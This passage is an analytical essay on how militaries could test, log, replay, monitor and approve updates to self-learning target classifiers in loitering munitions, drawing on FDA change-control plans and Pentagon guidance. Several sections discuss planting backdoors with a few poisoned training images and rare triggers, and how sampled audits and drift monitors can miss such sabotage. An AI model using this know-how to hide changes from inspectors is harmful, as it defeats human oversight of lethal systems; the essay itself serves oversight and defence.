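A different sensor can help somewhat. A thermal camera could rule out a cold heap of tyres, but it would not rule out a bus that had just been driven. It would also rule out a tank whose engine had been off all night. If the learned classifier mistakes 1 per cent of buses for tanks and the second check passes 10 per cent of buses, only 0.1 per cent get through both, provided the two make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make mistakes on the same buses, more will get through.

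Limiting the area where the munitions operate may do more for civilians than any check on recognition. Suppose learning raises the share of civilian vehicles that the munitions mistake for tanks from 1 to 2 per cent. Mistakes would rise on average from 9.5 to 19 in an area with 950 civilian vehicles, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 in a smaller area with 20. The monitor enforces this limit without recognising anything, and the limit works whether the extra mistakes come from poor labels, forgetting or an enemy's deception. However, it depends on somebody knowing where the civilians are and on the civilians staying there.

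A munition also has an easier fallback than an aircraft. Until it commits to its dive, it can break off and fly home, usually without harming anyone. But if an automatic gun defending a base against drones holds its fire, people inside the base may be killed.

### Learning only when to hold fire

Boothby's legal distinction between learning to spare civilians and learning to loosen limits can be turned into an engineering rule. The munition carries both classifiers and may strike only if

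approved score ≥ 0.80 **and** learned score ≥ 0.80

No matter how the learned classifier changes, it can only remove strikes that the approved version would have made on the same picture. A short fixed program can enforce this, and technicians can hash that program along with the approved weights. Nobody needs to calculate L or inspect the learned weights, but the weapon needs extra memory and computing power to run a second classifier.

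The rule would help with the cars that have mattresses on their roofs. The approved classifier scores them at 0.83, and a learned classifier that scored them at 0.30 would stop the attack. But the munition would still need a reliable label to learn from. If it trained on its own guesses, the rule would not correct the original mistake.

The rule would not help with tanks covered in tyres. An enemy could also exploit it by training the munitions to hold fire, for example by exposing them to many tanks painted like ambulances in the hope that they would start to classify ordinary tanks as ambulances too.

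Although the rule reduces strikes on any given picture, learning can still increase the number of civilian vehicles hit, because a munition that passes up one target flies on and sees others. Suppose each munition searches among 50 tanks and 950 civilian vehicles until it strikes something, and the approved classifier accepts 80 per cent of the tanks and 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles. For every 1,000 vehicles examined, it would accept 40 tanks and 9.5 civilian vehicles, so about 19 of every 100 munitions would hit a civilian vehicle. If bad learning then made the munitions reject half of those 40 tanks but none of the 9.5 civilian vehicles, about 32 of every 100 would hit a civilian vehicle.

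The army could fix this by making a munition fly home whenever the learned classifier blocks a strike that the approved one would have allowed. If nothing else about the flight changed, the munition could then hit only what the approved version would have hit. But the army would waste more flights, and an enemy able to trigger the rule could send munitions home.

### Drift inside the limits

A weapon can also get worse without ever leaving its envelope, partly because small changes can accumulate when each is measured from the previous night's weights. If the army allows a distance of 0.01 each night, the total can reach 0.30 after 30 nights. With L = 50, a raw score could then move by 15 instead of 0.5. Measuring from the approved weights every time prevents this buildup and matches the comparison that Directive 3000.09 requires for modified weapons.

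The F-15's floating limiter was designed to let slow changes through, because a damaged aircraft may need a large, lasting correction. Its window moved with the network's commands, and only fixed outer limits stopped the commands from drifting further. A similar window around a munition's scores would catch a sudden jump but would miss a classifier getting slightly worse each night, because the window would move with the scores.

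Limits on behaviour can miss drift. Suppose the share of civilian vehicles that a munition mistakes for tanks rises from 1 to 4 per cent over a month. Every strike still falls inside the marked area and the approved hours, and the classifier labels every target "tank". A commander who read the monitor's log would therefore find no violations for that month.

Periodic resets would remove such errors, but they would also erase useful learning. If the army wants to keep what a munition has learned, somebody has to test the changed classifier, even if the monitor has recorded no problems.

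## What can an inspector check once the weights have changed?

Once a munition has retrained itself, its weights no longer match the approved file. An inspector can still check the parts of the software that should not have changed, the record of how the weights changed, and how the new classifier behaves. Records can be exact to the last bit, but they show only where the weights came from. The inspector has to test the munition to estimate how likely it is to strike a bus.

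Suppose each of the 500 munitions trains at the depot overnight on the pictures it took that day, and the inspector has until morning.

### Hashing the parts that stay the same

The learning program, the approved starting weights, the run-time monitor and the settings file should be identical on every munition, so the inspector can hash them as before. The settings matter because they include the learning rate. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 makes every training step a hundred times larger without changing the program.

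If everything matches, the munition has the approved starting point, the approved learning method and its limits in place. But all 500 munitions can pass this check even if each has a different classifier, including one that has learned to classify heaps of tyres as targets.

A file that matches the approved version can also mislead an inspector. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a language model that keeps learning in use while the 4-bit file its makers released stays unchanged. The paper identifies loss of certification as the main drawback of learning after release, because tests and sign-offs refer to one exact file. Keeping the file unchanged would not be enough for a weapon, because the old tests would no longer describe its behaviour once it had learned.

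### A log in which each entry depends on the last

For every training step, the munition can write a log entry containing a single hash of the new weights, the pictures used and the previous entry's hash. Altering or removing an entry then changes every later hash. In a small test in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026), changing the weights by 0.01 at step 3 of 10 altered all eight hashes from that step on.

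The inspector needs a copy of the last hash from somewhere other than the munition. Otherwise, anyone who controlled the munition could alter step 3, recalculate the later hashes and present a log with no visible break. They could also cut off the last few entries, since the rest would still be a valid log. Sending the last hash elsewhere as soon as training ends would let the inspector detect either change. A hash has 256 bits, so even a link that carries 300 bits a second could send it in under a second.

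An unbroken log shows that nobody changed the entries later, but the entries could have been false from the start. For example, a tampered learning program could record one set of pictures and train on another.

### Replaying the training

The inspector can check whether the entries are true by repeating the training on another computer, using the same starting weights and the same pictures in the same order. The result should have the same hash. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes log records designed for this. Each record links the model before an update, the data used and the model afterwards, so an inspector can replay any update separately.

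Replay takes about as much computing as the training did. If each munition trains for an hour, 50 computers need ten hours to check all 500. The method in *Training Witnesses* reduces the work by replaying a random sample of records. If the inspector replays 5 per cent, the chance of catching at least one false record is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) when 100 of a munition's records are false, but only 5 per cent when one is. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Sampling is therefore least likely to catch the kind of small change that a saboteur might prefer.

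A replay can also fail without any cheating, because computers round their results. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so they can produce slightly different weights and therefore completely different hashes.

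One response is to accept small differences. *SciCheck* (2026) uses a tolerance when it checks short stretches of training from a recorded starting point. But a tolerance leaves room for a small deliberate change, which might move a borderline picture across the strike threshold.

Exact replay is better, and engineers have made it much more practical:

- In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs its rounding decisions and the auditor follows them. This gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip, including for an image classifier about the size of the munition's.
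- Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every calculation while training a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay any step, bit for bit, on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. Training cost about five times as much as with optimised software.
- *CertiSum* (2026), from November, reports bit-identical training on AMD and NVIDIA chips, often faster than conventional 16-bit training.

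These results come from computers larger than those a munition carries. An army could avoid most of the difficulty by keeping spare munition chips at the depot and replaying the training on them, because common machine-learning software has a mode that reproduces results exactly on the same kind of machine.

A successful replay proves that the approved program turned the approved weights and the logged pictures into the new weights. It does not show that the pictures were genuine or the labels correct. If a munition wrongly labelled a heap of tyres "tank", the replay will use the same wrong label and produce the same weights.

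### Registering each version before use

The munition could train a copy of its classifier and keep flying with the original until the army registers the new version. To register it, the army would submit the new hash with the log, the inspector would run the checks, and an authorised person would sign the hash. The munition's loading program would accept only signed versions, so the ordinary hash check would work again.

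Registration shows which version each munition is running, and this also helps investigators after a mistaken strike. But a munition that learns in flight no longer matches its registered version after the first training step.

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) sets similar rules for less dangerous equipment, small devices that block hostile network traffic. It requires model updates to have version numbers, pass validation before they take effect, and be reversible. According to Schumeg, the US Army's release process already includes a check on whether somebody has audited a weapon's configuration. In *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Schumeg and Werner (2023) propose a separate approval step for each learned model that certifies both the algorithm and its data. They also want the data certified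 before training starts. A munition that trains on the day's pictures could meet that condition only if people checked the pictures first.

The table applies these four checks to three invented faults.

| Fault | Hash of fixed parts | Linked log | Replay | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights after registration | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| An altered program leaves 20 training pictures out of the log | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
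| The munition trains on a heap of tyres labelled "tank" | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Learning in the field is most likely to produce the last kind of fault, which the inspector can find only by looking at the pictures or testing the classifier.

### How many trials a test needs

Let one trial be a picture of a civilian vehicle, and let a failure be a score for "tank" of 0.80 or more. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

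*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 / *n*, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. Even this standard is not very strict, because a munition with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about one mistake if it examined all the vehicles in an area with 950 civilian vehicles.

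If 500 munitions learn every night and each needs 3,000 trials, the army must run 1.5 million trials a day. If each trial were a ten-minute live flight, that would take 250,000 flight hours a day and require about 10,400 munitions in the air round the clock. With stored pictures, each munition can finish in 30 seconds at 100 pictures a second, and all 500 can use the same 3,000 pictures.

The difficulty is getting 3,000 independent, correctly labelled pictures that resemble what the munitions will encounter the next day. Three thousand video frames of 30 buses may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

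A 95 per cent test also lets some bad versions through. If all 500 classifiers had a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an average of about 25 would pass each night. To keep the chance that any of them passed below 5 per cent, the army would need about 9,200 trials per munition, or 4.6 million a night.

### Three ways to save trials

A simulator can produce millions of trials cheaply, but the army has to assume that the classifier fails as often on simulated vehicles as on real ones. Suppose it mistakes 3 in 1,000 real civilian vehicles for tanks, always because of mud that the simulator does not draw. It could then pass a million simulated trials without revealing the fault. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says more generally that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

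**Testing only what changed.** When a programmer edits one part of a conventional program, testers can often concentrate on the parts that depend on it. Retraining a classifier can affect its decisions about any category of object, so testers have to compare the old and new classifiers' decisions. They run both on 100,000 unlabelled pictures and have people label only those on which the two disagree, perhaps 400. If 50 of these are new mistaken strikes, retraining has added at most 50 mistaken strikes per 100,000 pictures.

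Comparing the old and new versions saves a lot of labelling, but it assumes that the old version's error rate still holds. The comparison cannot find mistakes that both versions make. If both give a car with a mattress on its roof a score of 0.83, nobody looks at the picture because the versions agree.

If all 500 munitions adopt the same new classifier, 3,000 trials cover the fleet. This reduces testing by far more than any other option. It depends mainly on every munition having the tested file, which a hash check can confirm. The army must also assume that one version suits every unit's surroundings. Sharing a version also means giving up separate learning, which was the reason for the extra trials.

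### Using the same test pictures again

The Department of Defense's testing manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), provides for adding pictures over time to the independent test set, which developers never see. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) explains that developers who change a model in response to each test result gradually learn about the test data even if they never see it, so later versions can pass by fitting that data.

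Revealing only "pass" or "fail" limits how much information about the test pictures gets out. Over ten nights, those results could lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different versions of a munition. To allow for all of them, a tester needs about 9,900 pictures to keep below 5 per cent the total chance of passing a version with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each further night adds about 690 pictures, compared with 3,000 for a fresh set. If testers reveal which pictures failed, this calculation no longer applies.

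A series of updates can also make a product worse even though each one passes review, a problem that *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls "bio-creep." In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control accumulated error. Two stricter rules limited it while keeping most of the benefit of good updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such error control depends on the data keeping the same distribution. An enemy can deliberately change that distribution by altering its camouflage.

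### Monitoring for drift

Drift monitoring continues after the test, while the munition is in use. Without correct labels, a monitor needs some substitute for the error rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, used the model's own uncertainty. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Before deployment, it measures the original model's error on labelled pictures.
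2. After each update, it uses 1,000 labelled pictures to reset the level of uncertainty that suggests a mistake.
3. It estimates a lower limit on the changing model's average error since monitoring began.
4. It raises an alarm if that limit exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance, usually five percentage points.

The alarm sounded within 25 steps on severely degraded pictures for every adaptation method tested. It did not sound on unchanged pictures or on satellite images that had changed too little to cross the limit. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every picture the same label. That is a good result for a monitor without labels from the field, and a munition could store the 1,000 pictures.

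The monitor was less reliable with two methods that adapt only a model's final layer. Its alarm failed under severe change until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different measure. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the delay before the alarm may be too long where late detection has serious consequences, and that checking the method's main assumption requires labelled data from the field.

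Averaging adds to the delay. Suppose the original error is 5 per cent, the alarm level is 10 per cent, and a munition has run normally for 1,000 batches of pictures. If its error then jumps to 25 per cent, the average takes about another 333 batches to reach 10 per cent. At 64 pictures a batch and one picture a second, that is nearly six hours. Restarting the average before each flight would shorten the delay but give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers allowed a false-alarm chance of up to 20 per cent, which could mean an average of up to 100 false alarms for 500 munitions working normally.

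The monitor also tracks overall error, which can hide a rare, serious fault.

### American guidance on testing after fielding

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers most of these problems. It describes test results for a system that learns in use as only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and testers must then find out how it behaves on other brown ground. The guidebook warns that a system may forget its training for rare but important situations because it mostly encounters common ones. It also lists the opposite risk, that forces will field weaker systems because they rejected useful learning or made testing it too burdensome.

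The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". It asks evaluators to draw conclusions that apply beyond the versions they tested, and tells programmes to keep the test teams and equipment they would normally reduce after fielding. It does not solve the underlying problem that no theory reliably predicts how an untested version will behave.

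The testing manual is more concrete. Test plans must track versions of models and data, and specify when, how and how often models train. Programmes must set criteria for new tests after fielding. Testers must help ensure that drift is detected promptly and that the system can return to an earlier version. A Pentagon checklist, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, adds that teams should make sure new data does not degrade the system. The manual does not set an acceptable failure rate or a number of trials, so a programme could follow it with 300 trials or 30,000.

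Staff shortages may limit oversight in practice. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes the same congressional audit, in which officials said that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

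### Rare and hidden behaviour

A clean test result supports claims only about situations like those tested. The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that such a system could encounter billions to trillions of combinations of conditions, so a test of 3,000 pictures will leave out nearly all of them.

Suppose a munition's classifier has learned to treat any lorry with a yellow tarpaulin as a tank, and one civilian vehicle in 100,000 has such a tarpaulin. A random test set of 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles has only a 3 per cent chance of including one, so the classifier will probably pass, and its average failure rate is in fact low. If a relief agency then fits yellow tarpaulins to 200 lorries, the munitions will attack them.

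An enemy can create this situation deliberately by choosing a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. A pattern of 100 black and white squares has about 10³⁰ possible arrangements. The backdoor can be built to respond to only a few of them, and ordinary pictures will not set it off. More trials of the same kind would reduce uncertainty about ordinary traffic, but they would not make the trigger much easier to find.

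Inspectors can search the logged training pictures for repeated marks, and exact replay can reveal training data that somebody left out. Testers can also choose pictures meant to make the munition fail, rather than choosing them at random. The guidebook recommends trying to make it fail even after fielding. For example, testers might add tarpaulins, crosses and unusual patterns to pictures of buses and see which ones raise the score for "tank". Finding a trigger would prove that the version is unsafe, but testers could also miss one.

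## Can a plan of changes be approved in advance?

If an enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks, the army will have to keep updating the munitions' classifier. If senior officials had to approve each version, the weapon would spend much of its service life awaiting approval. They could instead approve a change plan, a document that lists the changes the army may make, the tests for each one and the changes that need a new review. The officials would review the plan once, and their subordinates would apply it to each version.

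Gregory Allen suggested approving a plan of changes in advance in the 2022 CSIS article where he asked whether every retraining would restart the senior review. Under his proposal, the officials would judge the process for producing new training data and the procedures for deciding whether an update is reliable enough. They would also state which new features would trigger another review. Allen discussed the idea in only a few lines and did not say who would run the tests or what would happen if an update failed them.

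The 2023 directive seems to allow such a plan. It requires a new review only when a changed weapon falls outside the scope of what officials approved, and a plan could describe that scope. The Pentagon checklist *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* already includes an item on planning how to update a system's assessments. The item applies when teams add functions, detect drift or train on data outside the scope of the original datasets. According to a note, such changes can restart the senior review.

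### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system of this kind. A company normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let companies put a "predetermined change control plan" in their application. Once the FDA authorises the device and its plan together, the company can make the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance, which is not binding, is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It reissued a December 2024 text and kept the same three parts:

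1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a small number, each specific enough to test. The company should state how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same ones.
2. The modification protocol explains how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a version fails and the company cannot resolve the failure, it records this and does not release the version.
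3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows the limits of a plan. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. After one round of retraining, the model can also predict emergencies. The company needs a new authorisation to advertise this, because the plan contains no test for predictions. Similarly, if the army retrained its classifier on covered tanks and found that it also recognised artillery, a plan for tanks would not let the munitions attack artillery.

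A company that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

The guidance also covers devices that update their own models automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency will consider plans for these devices but notes the extra complexity, and it suggests that companies set limits on what automatic updates may do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies generally lock their devices after authorisation. The FDA's system is therefore good evidence about planned central retraining but offers little experience with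 devices that learn in use.

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a change plan, even for central retraining. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Of the 794 authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a change plan, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, reported in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). A narrower count, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Dabek's team called the low use a missed opportunity and said that the barriers remain unidentified. Companies may find it hard to specify useful changes years ahead. An army would find this harder, because its enemy chooses what the weapon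 has to adapt to.

Some companies have updated their models under these plans, including the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The FDA had authorised Fibresolve's plan with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the first, on patients whose data had not been used for training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

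### A worked decision rule

The FDA lets companies choose the figures used to decide whether an update passes. Afdideh and colleagues built a program that makes this decision for hospital models, including one that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It gives each retrained model one of four results: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians for review, or reject.

The sepsis program rejects any model that catches less than 65 per cent of cases. It also sends a new model for review if its figure is more than 1.5 percentage points below a fixed reference of 72.3 per cent. One retrained model caught 70.2 per cent, which was well above the minimum but 2.1 points below the reference, so the program sent it for review. Because the reference is fixed, the program also detects gradual decline. If each update lost 1.4 points, the second would trigger a review.

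A separate alarm shows whether the version in use is at risk. In one test, the researchers fed the program badly corrupted data. It rejected the new model and sounded the alarm for the old one, so the hospital had no model it could trust. An army's plan also needs an instruction for that situation, because returning to the previous version doesn't help if that version is failing too. The researchers designed most of the sepsis tests to produce particular results, and they describe their thresholds as illustrative. The experiment therefore shows that the rules work as written, but not that the thresholds are right.

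### The EU, cars and aircraft

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be.

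The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the munitions would fall outside it. Most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even without that delay, regulators have had almost no time to find out how the exception works.

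Allen compared the 2022 proposal to how the car industry regulates software updates. The closest match is UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. A national authority audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the update affects anything the vehicle's type approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority; otherwise, it can release the update and keep a record. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software version or enter a safe state.

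This is the kind of process approval Allen had in mind, and carmakers now use it routinely. But it relies on the manufacturer to recognise which updates matter, and with a retrained classifier the manufacturer has to run tests to find out.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not models that keep learning in operation. An airline's supplier could retrain a model on the ground and apply for approval of the new version, but the guidance provides no way to approve a model that changes its own weights in flight. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Those may have changed since, but allowing models to learn in flight would be a major departure from the 2024 guidance.

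### A change plan for the munitions

The plan below is an invented draft for the 500 munitions. It sorts changes by what they could do to people on the ground, because the size of a software change is a poor guide to its effects.

| | Unit release | Central release | New senior or legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Settings within approved ranges; smaller search areas | New weights for the same target, mission and terrain | New targets or terrain; learning on the munition; changes to the run-time monitor, the approved ranges or the plan |
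| Tests | Check of hashes and ranges; 500 stored pictures | 3,000 unseen pictures of civilian objects with no mistaken strike; comparison with the original and latest versions; simulated flights | Operational test of the whole weapon; full legal review |
| Time to decide | 4 hours | 48 hours | 30 days |
| Release expires after | 14 days | 60 days | 1 year |
| Signatory | Battalion commander, advised by the unit's lawyer | Head of a test authority outside the programme, after a lawyer confirms that the existing legal opinion still holds | The senior officials named in Directive 3000.09, the army's central legal office, or both |
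| Way back | Reload the previous settings | Reload the previous central release or the original version | Keep the last approved version |

If a signatory misses the deadline, the update is not approved and the munitions keep their current version. If a missed deadline counted as approval, an overworked test authority would approve updates by falling behind. Releases expire because the enemy and the surroundings change, which makes old test results less informative.

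Any commander can, without a signature, order a return to the fallback version. Every munition carries that version in protected storage, so a unit that has lost contact with the laboratory can still restore it. If the fallback is dangerous too, as it would be to the cars with mattresses on their roofs, the commander must ground the munitions.

In the tyre example, the tyres appear on Monday evening and, as before, no setting within the unit's approved ranges solves the problem. The laboratory has a retrained classifier ready on Tuesday evening, and the test authority has until Thursday evening to decide. If the new version passes, the army has fixed the problem within three days.

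Suppose instead that the new version classifies a heap of tyres beside a farmhouse as a tank. The test authority rejects it, the laboratory adds pictures of tyre heaps to the training data, and a second version passes on Sunday evening, six days after the tyres appeared. On the earlier assumptions, with a new countermeasure every 14 days, one such rejection per countermeasure would lower the average success rate from 69 per cent to about 59 per cent (80 − 50 × 6/14). Commanders will notice that loss, but the farmer will not know what the rejection prevented, so most of the pressure on the test authority will be to approve new versions.

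Under the plan, senior officials would decide whether to allow learning on the munition. They could approve it within set limits, as the FDA suggests for automatic updates, but either someone would still have to test 500 separate classifiers or the officials would have to accept untested versions.

### Does the Accelerated Mission Software guidance reach weapons?

*Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), a set of new software rules from the Pentagon's chief information officer, took effect in September 2026. DoW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. News coverage, such as *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), focused on the rules for programmers who use AI.

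Its scope is much wider, and its terms cover weapons, with no exemption for them. It applies to "all software throughout its lifecycle", except software in research and prototyping until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Its procedures extend to embedded systems, and it defines covered software to include firmware, the software stored permanently in a device. Its preferred route for buying software is also open to weapon systems, according to DAU's *Software Acquisition*, a page from the Pentagon's acquisition university. The munitions' classifier would fall within these rules.

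Parts of the instruction would support a change plan. The responsible organisation must set measurable benchmarks for an AI-enabled capability, verify that the capability meets them before deploying it, and keep monitoring it in use. Operational testers must accept validated results from automated tests if those tests are realistic enough. Covered software must have a way to recover or return to an earlier version.

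Other parts of the instruction seem to conflict with the senior review, which is a final gate. The instruction treats testing and compliance checks as "continuous activities, not final gates", and it tells the services to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level". A programme manager could cite that second phrase to avoid sending a disputed retraining to senior officials. But the instruction never mentions Directive 3000.09, even in its list of references, and does not waive the directive's requirements. The better reading is that both apply, so a service can delegate only decisions that the directive does not reserve for senior officials.

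The DoW instruction requires a person to review and approve "AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality", which might restrict learning on the weapon. The drafters were evidently thinking of AI that writes code, but the literal wording could also cover a munition that rewrites the weights of its own classifier. If so, the munition could not use the new weights until a person had approved them. The instruction also requires an observable build process and a verifiable record of where software came from, which would be hard to provide for weights trained in flight. A programme could request an exception to either rule.

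### Stretching the plan

Suppose the plan lets the test authority release any classifier that "improves recognition of concealed tanks". The enemy disguises its tanks with tyres, then with nets, and then parks them inside barns. To keep its munitions useful, the programme could retrain them to recognise a barn with fresh track marks outside. This arguably improves recognition of concealed tanks, but the munitions would now dive at farm buildings. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because each step resembled the one before.

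Narrower wording would prevent this. The plan could name the permitted disguises and require that the visible outline of a tank remain part of every target. It could also include a protected set of pictures, such as barns, buses and ambulances, and forbid any update that would make the weapon strike a picture it previously spared. The test authority would then have an objective reason to refuse an update. But a plan that names tyres and nets does not cover whatever the enemy tries next, and the army would need a new senior review just when it was most pressed for time. A broader plan would last longer but be easier to stretch. A yearly renewal helps with both problems, because officials can then compare the current version with the one they first approved.

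The FDA has an advantage here because it is independent of the companies that want to change their devices, whereas a military service makes the first judgement about its own weapon. The draft therefore gives control of central release to a test authority outside the programme. An approval could also require the service to send senior officials the updates it considered borderline, including those it decided were within the plan.

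### Too few testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be an obvious supervisor for such a test authority, but the office is shrinking. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46. The two-thirds budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported would be in addition to that.

If the Pentagon had 20 types of learning weapon and each needed an update every two weeks, testers would have to decide on 520 versions a year, or about two every working day. The services' own test organisations conduct most operational tests, so the central office would not do all of this itself, and automated tests could handle much of the routine work. People would still have to collect new pictures, check their labels, investigate failures and notice when the tests no longer matched conditions at the front. With too few people, the authority would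 either miss its deadlines or rely on old pictures. Relying on old pictures would be more dangerous, because updates would keep passing outdated tests.

A change plan therefore shifts much of the work of approval from senior officials to testers. If the Pentagon adopts the plan but cuts the testers, it reduces senior review without funding the testing meant to replace it.

### Little feedback from combat

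A change plan depends on someone noticing when a released version performs badly. This is easier in hospitals than in war, because doctors often learn later whether a patient had the disease. Even so, Afdideh and colleagues explain that the FDA's database of harmful incidents misses gradual loss of accuracy, which does not count as a reportable event. A munition destroys itself when it strikes, the army may not control the ground where it hit, and the people best placed to report a mistake may be dead or on the enemy's side.

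Checking for unusual inputs needs no such reports. With data from two real hospitals, the sepsis program's check always detected the change of hospital when it had batches of at least 500 patients, and it gave no false alarms. An army could use a similar check to detect that vehicles at the front had begun to look different, but the check would not show whether the munitions were hitting the wrong vehicles.

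The army could have a second drone film some of the strikes and send the recordings to reviewers outside the unit. The plan might require a release to be withdrawn if the reviewers did not receive 30 usable recordings within two weeks. The reviewers would catch gross faults, but 30 recordings without a mistake cannot rule out a failure rate of several per cent. Units might also film the strikes they expect to go well, so the test authority should choose which to record. The recordings can supplement the tests before release, but they are too limited to replace them.

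### Who really decides

If the classifier were updated every two weeks, the test authority would sign off on 26 versions in a year, while senior officials would sign off on only one plan. By the end of the year, those officials would be responsible for a weapon whose current version they had never considered. Critics can fairly object that this defeats the purpose of having senior civilians and the military's second-highest officer review the weapon.

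The best reply is that those officials cannot judge a classifier by looking at its weights anyway. They can judge how many mistaken strikes are acceptable, which objects the munitions must never attack and who may release a change. A good plan presents these choices to them as figures and named limits. If it requires only "acceptable performance", the person who writes the test, who may be an engineer or a contractor, decides what is acceptable.

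In wartime, the authority to approve changes would probably move further down the chain of command. In an article for the Lieber Institute, McKee and Colclough suggest delegating more legal reviews to lower levels during named combat operations. Units would get updates sooner, but officers would be signing them when they had the strongest reasons to approve. The plan could limit this delegation by setting the lowest level that may approve each kind of change, in war as well as peace.

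Senior officials could also receive a short notice of every central release, including its test results, and have the power to revoke the release. One weapon type would generate 26 notices a year, which a small staff could read. The 20 types in the example above would generate 520, and the officials would need independent staff to pick out the few that deserved their attention.
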